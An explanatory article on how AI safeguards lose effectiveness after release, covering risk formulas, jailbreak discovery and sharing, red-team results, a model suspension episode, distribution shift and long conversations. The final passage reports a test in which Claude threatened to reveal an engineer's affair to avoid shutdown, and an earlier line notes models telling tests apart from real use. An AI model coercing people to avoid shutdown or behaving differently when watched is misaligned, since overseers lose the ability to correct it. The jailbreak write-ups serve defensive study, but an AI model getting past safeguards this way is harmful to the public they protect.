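# Residual risk after mitigation in AI: why safeguards weaken over time and how to model the decline

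## What is residual risk, and why does it change over time?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product or system after safeguards are in place. Engineers use the term for machinery, and security specialists use it for computer networks. AI developers and regulators now apply it to large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. For example, a company may train a model to decline requests for help with a weapon and add a filter that catches many of the requests the training misses. The residual risk is the expected harm from the few requests that get past both.

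Developers usually estimate residual risk shortly before a release, so the estimate describes the system as it was then. Afterwards, people discover ways around the safeguards, new kinds of users arrive, the company updates the model, and the staff who check flagged conversations get busier. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, points out that risk can change with the data, the computing resources, the model itself and the conditions of deployment, so it is not a fixed property of a model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much recent work on AI safety for concentrating on the decision to release, whereas the makers of aircraft or military equipment go on evaluating a system until it leaves service.

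### Definitions

The standard vocabulary comes from product safety. Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...", and residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". A model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent is therefore a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to use that knowledge and how many people would be harmed.

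The guide also rules out a residual risk of zero. All products include hazards, so all carry some residual risk, and "safe" means only that the risk is tolerable. (Who decides what is tolerable is a matter of its own.)

ISO's general standard *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes benefits as well as harm. Guide 51 therefore fits AI safety better, but ISO 31000 is more explicit about time. Risks can "emerge, change or disappear" as circumstances change, and organisations should document the remaining risk and keep it under review so that their measures "become and remain effective". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a vocabulary identical to ISO 31073, also warns that residual risk can contain unidentified risk and that measures do not always have the effect people assume.

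"Safeguard" is the plain word for any measure that someone puts in place to reduce a risk. Guide 51 calls this a risk reduction measure, ISO 31000 calls it a control, and AI companies mostly call it a mitigation.

Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose with no safeguards. The term is common in business, but neither Guide 51 nor the ISO vocabulary has an entry for it. TechTarget's *residual risk*, a trade-press explainer, gives the usual formula that residual risk equals inherent risk minus the effect of the safeguards. For an AI model, inherent risk is mostly hypothetical, because developers seldom offer a powerful model to the public without safeguards and measure the resulting harm.

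Residual risk also depends on whose safeguards are counted. Electropedia (2013), an online dictionary from the electrical standards body IEC, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's safeguards from the risk left after the user has taken precautions too. A hospital that builds a service on a company's chatbot is in the user's position. It can add checks or remove some that came with the product.

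Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A model can have a large residual risk but a small marginal risk if a search engine would give a criminal much the same help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models whose parameters anyone can download, and concludes that research at the time was insufficient to characterise that risk.

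A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes several possible baselines, including the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and, more recently, competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify whether the baseline includes AI models already on the market. If it does, a model's marginal risk can fall merely because a rival has released a dangerous model. The first model's residual risk has not fallen, so marginal risk cannot be used as a measure of residual risk.

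### The main safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes most of the safeguards now in use. Before training a model, developers can remove dangerous material from the text it will learn from (data filtering). They can later train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training). Once the model is in service, input and output filters, which are usually smaller AI models, check what users send and what the model returns. Filters can pass doubtful cases to people for review. Developers can also end a suspicious session or ban the account. Access limits restrict who may use the model or certain of its abilities, for example by requiring proof of identity.

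Companies combine several of these safeguards because each has known gaps. Data filtering, for instance, loses its effect if a user supplies the missing knowledge in the conversation or through further training.

Guide 51 gives a reason to expect some safeguards to outlast others. Designers should first try to make the product safe in itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. ISO/IEC explain that built-in measures are likely to remain effective, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies this ranking to AI and places data filtering nearest to built-in safety. The ranking fits AI only loosely. Refusal training is built into the model, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that current methods change surface behaviour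 and leave the underlying capability unchanged. This makes refusal training closer to a guard in Guide 51's terms, as are the filters around the model. AI developers therefore depend a good deal on measures that engineers trust less over the long run.

### Four factors that change the risk

A short formula shows where a change in residual risk can come from:

**R(t) = N(t) × p(t) × (1 − e(t)) × D(t)**

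- R(t) is the expected damage per year at time t.
- N(t) is the number of harmful attempts per year. An attempt is one person's whole effort, however many messages it takes.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if no safeguard hinders it.
- e(t) is effectiveness, the share of attempts that the safeguards together stop, so 1 − e(t) is the share they fail to stop.
- D(t) is the average damage per success.

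With e at zero the formula gives the inherent risk.

Risk analysts already use most of this calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the whole chain occurs and by the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) likewise multiplies attempts per year, success probability and harm per success. Neither product has a separate term for safeguards. Anterola and colleagues instead apply a multiplier for how the model is released. It is 1 for a public online service, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a downloadable model, partly because people can remove the safeguards from it. A separate term for safeguard effectiveness makes it possible to see when the safeguards weaken.

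Suppose, for illustration, that people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year, that 2% would succeed without safeguards, and that the safeguards stop 95% of those. Without safeguards, 20 attempts would succeed each year. With them, the number is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1. If the safeguards' effectiveness falls to 90%, two attempts succeed, so a loss of five percentage points doubles the risk.

When safeguards fall from 95% to 90% effective, the residual risk doubles, because the share that gets through rises from 5% to 10%. The loss looks small because people tend to look at the share that the safeguards stop. In general, the risk grows in proportion to the share that gets through, so the same five-point loss matters more when the safeguards start out more effective. It multiplies the risk by only 1.1 if effectiveness starts at 50%, and by 6 if it starts at 99%.

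The other factors can raise residual risk just as much, even when the safeguards work as well as before. The table continues the example, with an invented figure of $10 million in damage per success.

| Change since release | Successes per year | Damage per year | Decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $10 million | |
| Attempts rise from 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | $20 million | No |
| Unhindered chance of success rises from 2% to 4% | 2 | $20 million | No |
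| Effectiveness falls from 95% to 90% | 2 | $20 million | Yes |
| Damage per success rises to $20 million | 1 | $20 million | No |

Decay means only a fall in effectiveness over time, so residual risk can rise without it. A company that retests its filters every month and finds them 95% effective each time has shown that they have not decayed, but its residual risk may have doubled because twice as many people are trying to get past them.

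Cybercrime researchers expect AI to increase several factors at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits uplift, the increase in expected harm from making an AI system available, into three kinds. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks criminals can launch, "efficacy uplift" is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. These correspond roughly to N, p and D.

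The formula multiplies averages, which can understate risk because skilled attackers are more likely both to get past a safeguard and to succeed afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that novices make 900 of the same 1,000 attempts, with a 1% chance of success and safeguards that stop 99%. Experts make the other 100, with an 11% chance of success and safeguards that stop 59%. The averages are still 2% and 95%, but the expected number of successes is 4.6 a year instead of 1, and experts account for nearly all of them. Applying the formula to each kind of attacker and attack separately and adding up the results avoids this problem. Murray and colleagues do this by building a separate model for each combination of actor, target and method that they select. This requires more data, which are scarce, so the inputs are often poorly supported. Anterola and colleagues, for example, describe all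 the parameter values in their cybercrime calculation as their own assumptions for illustration.

### Gradual decline, sudden failure and overstated effectiveness

Suppose a company measures a safeguard as 95% effective at release and 90% effective a year later. The safeguard may have weakened gradually, either because attackers learned a little each month or because users drifted towards topics and languages that it handles badly.

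A safeguard can also fail suddenly. It might stop 95% of attempts until someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the model that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and then stop perhaps 40% the next day. In the running example, the expected number of successes rises from one a year to twelve a year. The extra harm then depends on how quickly the company responds. A repair within a week limits it to about a fifth of one expected success, while a four-month delay allows between three and four. Engineers' mathematical models of the time until such a failure suit this case better than a smooth curve.

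The remaining possibility is that the safeguard never stopped more than 90%, and the first measurement was wrong. Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, depends on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures before deployment. The most advanced models also increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release harder, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

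If a safeguard's effectiveness was overstated from the start, discovering the error looks just like decay, because the record shows 95% and then 90% in both cases. If effectiveness fell steadily through the year, the expected number of successful attempts in that time was about 1.5, and next year will be worse. If it was 90% all along, the expected number was two, and next year will be much the same unless something else changes. Decay requires more frequent repair, while an overstated result requires better tests and casts doubt on every other safeguard that passed the old ones.

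Counting incidents seldom settles the matter, because a single year's count is not enough to distinguish a system that averages one incident a year from one that averages two. If incidents occur independently, the first system will have two or more in about 26% of years, and the second will have one or none in about 41%.

A better check is to keep a copy of the release version and run the new test on it. If the old copy scores 95% and the current system 90%, something in the system has changed. If both score 90%, the system is the same and the lower score comes from the attacks used in the new test. It may still be unclear whether real attackers could already use those attacks at release. If they could, the original figure was too high. If they learned them later, the figure was correct at the time and effectiveness has since declined, even though the software has not changed.

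Safeguards can also become more effective. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who collect real jailbreaks and add the fixes to the model's training, and it expects new safeguards to appear as others become less effective. If a repair raised the effectiveness of the safeguards in the example from 90% to 97%, the expected number of successes would fall from two a year to 0.6. Over several years, effectiveness may therefore decline gradually or drop suddenly, then rise after each repair. But training a model to be stricter may also make it decline legitimate requests, such as ordinary medical questions, and complaints about that give a company a reason to loosen the safeguard again.

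## How do attackers weaken a safeguard after release?

Outsiders can learn to get past the filters on an AI company's servers, even though they usually cannot alter them. Release speeds up this learning because far more people can search for failures, and automated tools make the search easier. Anyone who finds a failure can share it, and the same approach often works on other models.

### How one discovery spreads

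Before a release, only testers can look for failures. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 before the launch in June 2026. Anthropic also describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million people used a model and one in 10,000 of them spent an hour trying to get past its safeguards, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. Most of them would be less skilled than professional testers and would repeat each other's attempts, but they would also try languages, subjects and writing styles that a small team would miss.

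A member of the public who finds a failure may post it online instead of reporting it to the company as a professional tester would, and people who could never have found it can then copy it. In the earlier example of 900 novices and 100 experts, the safeguards stopped nearly all the novices, and the expected number of successes was 4.6 a year. If a shared jailbreak lets the novices past the safeguards as often as the experts, the number rises to 8.2. The increase is limited because the novices are still bad at carrying out the crime itself.

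Universal jailbreaks are the most useful to share. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, an attacker who wants serious help with hacking needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange requires its own jailbreak, the attack takes far more effort and the model's work gets worse. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

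An attack discovered on one model can also work on the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort to use. Two other simple attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time.

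Many companies block jailbreaks that circulate widely. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, so in *AI Security Leaderboard* they adapted the ideas behind them. Attackers can do the same, so blocking a published jailbreak may not stop similar ones.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives a rough idea of how many old jailbreaks survive a new release. Hall's firm, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. It found that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The Fable 5 test ended early, so 11 is a minimum. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and the counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak allows. Still, the fall from 130 to 11 suggests that a developer can remove most inherited weaknesses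 and still leave some.

Automation makes new jailbreaks easier to find. Timm and colleagues built software that assembles attacks from 67 known elements, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers use automation too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. Few criminals could afford a search that large, but they need to find only one failure, so the company has to find and fix as many as it can.

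### How developers respond

A developer has to learn about a failure before it can fix it. Companies hire outside testers, pay bounties and watch their own traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attacks, a policy that it admits hurts it with customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and proposed a severity scale for deciding which reports need the fastest response.

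Next, the company reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards and tests them again. OpenAI reports one such repair. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, and its staff measured how often an attacker using the jailbreak could complete tasks in a standard set of hacking exercises. With the safeguards set not to block anything, the success rate was 83.0%, almost the same as the model's normal 83.6%, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, the same attack succeeded 0% of the time.

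Companies can also act against the attacker. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses certain thresholds, and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It expects this to be especially useful against biological misuse, because someone trying to make a pathogen would probably need help with problems over many conversations. An attempt here means one person's whole effort, so a ban that ends it partway through makes the safeguards more effective, even if the model has already answered some questions it should have declined.

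Stronger safeguards also hinder ordinary users. OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it accepts that they get in the way of legitimate work. Users whose requests fail can retry them on a less capable model.

### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of tests in which experts posed as attackers. They found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, they obtained forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model would give without safeguards.

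The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert to develop a similar attack.

Much of that difference arises because attackers can reuse weaknesses that others have shared. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a public weakness, so the 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else spent discovering it. On the later system, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. If the expert had published it, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes. The time needed to break in can fall sharply after the first success unless the developer fixes the weakness.

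The comparison also covers only two systems and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. The institute saw much less progress in other subjects, among some developers and in open-weight models. The institute measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer. The result shows that the newer system started out stronger than the older one, but it doesn't show whether either kept its strength over time.

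In FAR.AI's tests in the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of searching for jailbreaks. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester against leading models from four companies. The attacks were tested with 360 harmful requests on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

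| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the $14,000 figure, which is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Testers can then estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend, but not the most, and there may be no successful attack for this kind of search to find.

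Having an expert choose the attacks, rather than choosing them at random, made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since the expert's attacks did best in the subjects where random attacks also did well. A developer can therefore use a cheap automated test to learn a good deal about where skilled attackers will succeed.

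The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An automated grader judged the answers, and in a check against human judgements it missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The biggest limitation is that FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, not methods that adjust to the model's replies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an automated test with 7,826 harmful requests, suggests that this omission matters, because both Claude models resisted most attacks and the successes came mainly from adaptive methods.

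Results from the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.6 give another reason not to conclude too much from a test that finds no jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the institute tested the model's safeguards over several rounds before the July release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. FAR.AI found none in the same model a few days after release, but by then OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute had reported. The institute's testers also had advantages that a real attacker lacks, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and a live view of how its filters judged each message. The two results are compatible, since cheap, fixed attacks no longer work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but skilled people with inside information could still break its safeguards within hours. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

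### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic had built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

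Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. In pre-release testing, an external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. SC Media reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, however, found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they had extended it to tasks with several steps, though they did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that its testing time had been short and its methods were new to this setting, so these times should not be used to rank Fable 5 against other models.

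On **9 June**, Anthropic released both models and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A researcher soon claimed publicly to have broken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the concern as the model's cybersecurity ability. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 search for software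 vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models for this, no leading developer could release anything new. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

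The government and Anthropic could both be right, because they were partly arguing about different things. The government had evidence that a safeguard had failed to block a task it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's answer was mostly about marginal risk, based on what people could already do with other models. Anthropic also explained that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak could get past them without reaching anything dangerous. The company ran the comparisons with other models itself, but at least one outside expert took a similar view of the danger. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, reported that Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy, but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique.

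The episode is consistent with the results of the tests before release, which were mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones. The episode shows that a company may have to withdraw its product because of a lesser failure even after investing heavily in testing against the worst kind.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the filter blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The Commerce Secretary reportedly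 wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how effective Fable 5's safeguards are overall. A different jailbreak might succeed much more often. The new filter also flags innocent requests more often during routine programming, which usually happens when developers close a gap quickly.

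### Safeguards that developers maintain and those they leave alone

Maintenance shortens the time for which each jailbreak works, though it does not stop people from finding new ones. Suppose someone publishes a new universal jailbreak every 60 days. If a company repairs each one within a week, a published jailbreak works against it about 12% of the time. If it repairs nothing, it is exposed continuously after the first publication, and each new jailbreak gives attackers another way in. This calculation leaves out jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which can keep working until the company detects them in use.

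DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to an example of a neglected safeguard. A jailbreak that was public before the model's release still worked perfectly on it, so Struppek and colleagues concluded that any updates to its safeguards had failed to address the jailbreak. They ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter. It can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

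The strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests followed more than a year of repeated work on several layers of defence. Newer or more capable models are not automatically harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. For example, the expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

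Maintenance can also mean loosening a safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Users were interrupted less often when they asked about symptoms or laboratory results. The 85% figure measures the benefit to users. A company would need a separate test to find out whether the looser filter misses more of the dangerous requests.

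## What happens to a safeguard when its data, users or setting change?

A safeguard can become less effective even when nobody is trying to get past it. Developers build and test a filter on requests from one period, but the requests later change. For example, a chatbot becomes popular in a new country, teenagers start asking it for advice, or a company connects the chatbot to its email system. The filter still applies the same rules, which suit the new requests less well. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a system and the inputs it now receives.

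### Three kinds of distribution shift

A typical filter scores each request on how harmful it appears and blocks those above a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers choose the threshold using test data, so it may become a poor choice once real requests stop resembling that data.

If x stands for a request and y for whether it is harmful, the shift can take three forms:

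- **Input shift** is a change in the kinds of requests people send, P(x). Any particular request is as harmful as it was before, so P(y|x) stays the same.
- **Prevalence shift** is a change in how common harmful requests are, P(y). Harmful requests look the way they did before, and so do harmless ones, so P(x|y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift** is a change in which requests count as harmful, P(y|x).

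Language is a simple case of input shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses 2% of harmful requests in its main language and 20% in another language, which was rare in its training data. At release, 5% of harmful requests are in the second language. Later, the share is 30%. For every 1,000 harmful requests, the results are:

| | Requests at release | Missed | Requests later | Missed |
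|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 950 | 19 | 700 | 14 |
| Second language | 50 | 10 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 (2.9%) | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) |

About two and a half times as many harmful requests now get past the filter, although the filter and its miss rate in each language have not changed since release. Improving the filter in the main language would help little, because even perfect performance there would leave 60 misses in the second language. Reducing the second language's miss rate from 20% to 5% would bring total misses back to 29.

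A prevalence shift changes the number of harmful cases a safeguard misses but not the share it misses. When prevalence rises, residual risk rises even though the safeguard has not weakened, as with the doubling of harmful attempts in the first section's table.

When harmful requests become rarer, a larger share of a filter's alarms are false. If the same filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and only ten requests in a million are harmful, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company that receives mostly false alarms has a reason to raise the threshold for flagging, but if harmful requests become common again, the filter will then miss more of them.

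Concept shift occurs when a company revises its rules or learns of a harm that it had not planned for. ChatGPT's early safeguards for people in distress concentrated on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a case they could miss, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says enthusiastically that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as playful and encouraged it. Two months later, OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests for its models.

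OpenAI then ran an older and a newer version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The older version behaved as intended in 77% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, but in only 50% of those about emotional reliance and 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The newer version scored between 91% and 97% in all three areas. The older version did best in the area where OpenAI had been training its models for longest, as concept shift would produce. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the size of the gap is only suggestive evidence of concept shift.

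A fixed filter can lose a lot of its effectiveness this way. Suppose the filter in the example stops 97.1% of harmful requests under the old definition. If the company then recognises a new type of harm that makes up a fifth of all harmful requests, and the filter stops only 10% of those, its effectiveness falls to about 80%. Lowering the threshold may not help, because the filter never learned to give the new type a high score. Lowering it works better when the filter recognises the harm but scores it slightly too low. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that this was the usual reason ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, and that it was adjusting its thresholds.

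### How machine-learning models age

Long before chatbots were common, engineers knew that predictive models become less accurate over time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used 32 datasets, each covering several years: weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They tried four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear formula to a small neural network, on each dataset, making 128 combinations.

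The researchers imitated what happens when a company puts a model into service. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and then tested the model on data from some days or months later. They repeated this thousands of times with different dates and delays. Their measure was the relative error:

**Relative error = error at a given age ÷ error just after training**

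A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its average squared error has doubled. The researchers included only combinations that predicted well at the start, and they avoided data with sudden jumps.

Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the combinations, but the decline took several forms. Some models got worse slowly. Others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before it failed, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the errors became more variable, so an average would have hidden the problem. The errors of some flight-delay and waiting-time models also rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even though the data showed no obvious seasons. Testing such a model only in its good months would overestimate its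 accuracy.

A model that nobody retrains always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, have changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from change in the data and that its true causes lie in the models. Their experiment does show that the change may be too subtle to notice in the data, and that one model may be far more sensitive to it than another.

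The study is less useful for predicting how quickly a chatbot's safeguards will decline. The 91% is the share of combinations in which accuracy fell by any amount. The models were small by current standards and predicted numbers such as minutes of delay, whereas a safety filter sorts text into permitted and forbidden. The irregular pattern probably does carry over, so a filter that has worked well for a year may still fail suddenly.

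Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it requires recent data with correct answers and can introduce new errors. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided automatic retraining for this reason. These industries must choose between keeping a model as it ages and adopting a new one whose faults they don't yet know.

### Long conversations

A single conversation can also take a chatbot outside the conditions it was tested in. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, which are the most common kind, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

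OpenAI did not give a cause or a failure rate. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after several hundred messages its input looks very different from a single question. The model does not change during the conversation, and the weakening largely disappears when the user starts a new one. Across the whole service, the safeguards therefore become less effective over the months only if long conversations become more common, just as the filter's total misses rose with the share of the second language.

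In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined an extreme case, a conversation of more than a million words. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript. Existing software could therefore detect the problem, but the conversation continued.

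After its August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October, it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new test of long conversations, which it had selected because they were likely to cause failures.

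OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. They address a gap that even a perfect safeguard within one conversation would leave, since a user might mention wanting to hurt someone on Monday and ask an apparently innocent question in a new conversation on Thursday. OpenAI also trained the model to give more weight to earlier messages in the same conversation.

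According to OpenAI, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how much failures fell. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 40% to 60%, which would reduce failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three quarters. They cannot have started at 95%, because a 50% rise would take them above 100%. The May test must therefore have been harder than the October test or have measured something else, so the two results can't be used to show a trend. OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

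All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and an outside group reached a much less favourable conclusion about teenage users. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with extra protections and alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new version. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. The institute chose its own prompts and standards, so its findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's figures. They do suggest that a company should measure a safeguard separately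 for each group of users and not assume that an update has improved every part of it.

### New settings for the same training

Many companies now use the models behind chatbots as agents that carry out tasks with software tools, such as sending emails or running programs. Safety training that works in conversation may not work for an agent. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2025 when it tested its Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios. In one, Claude was working as an agent and received information that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

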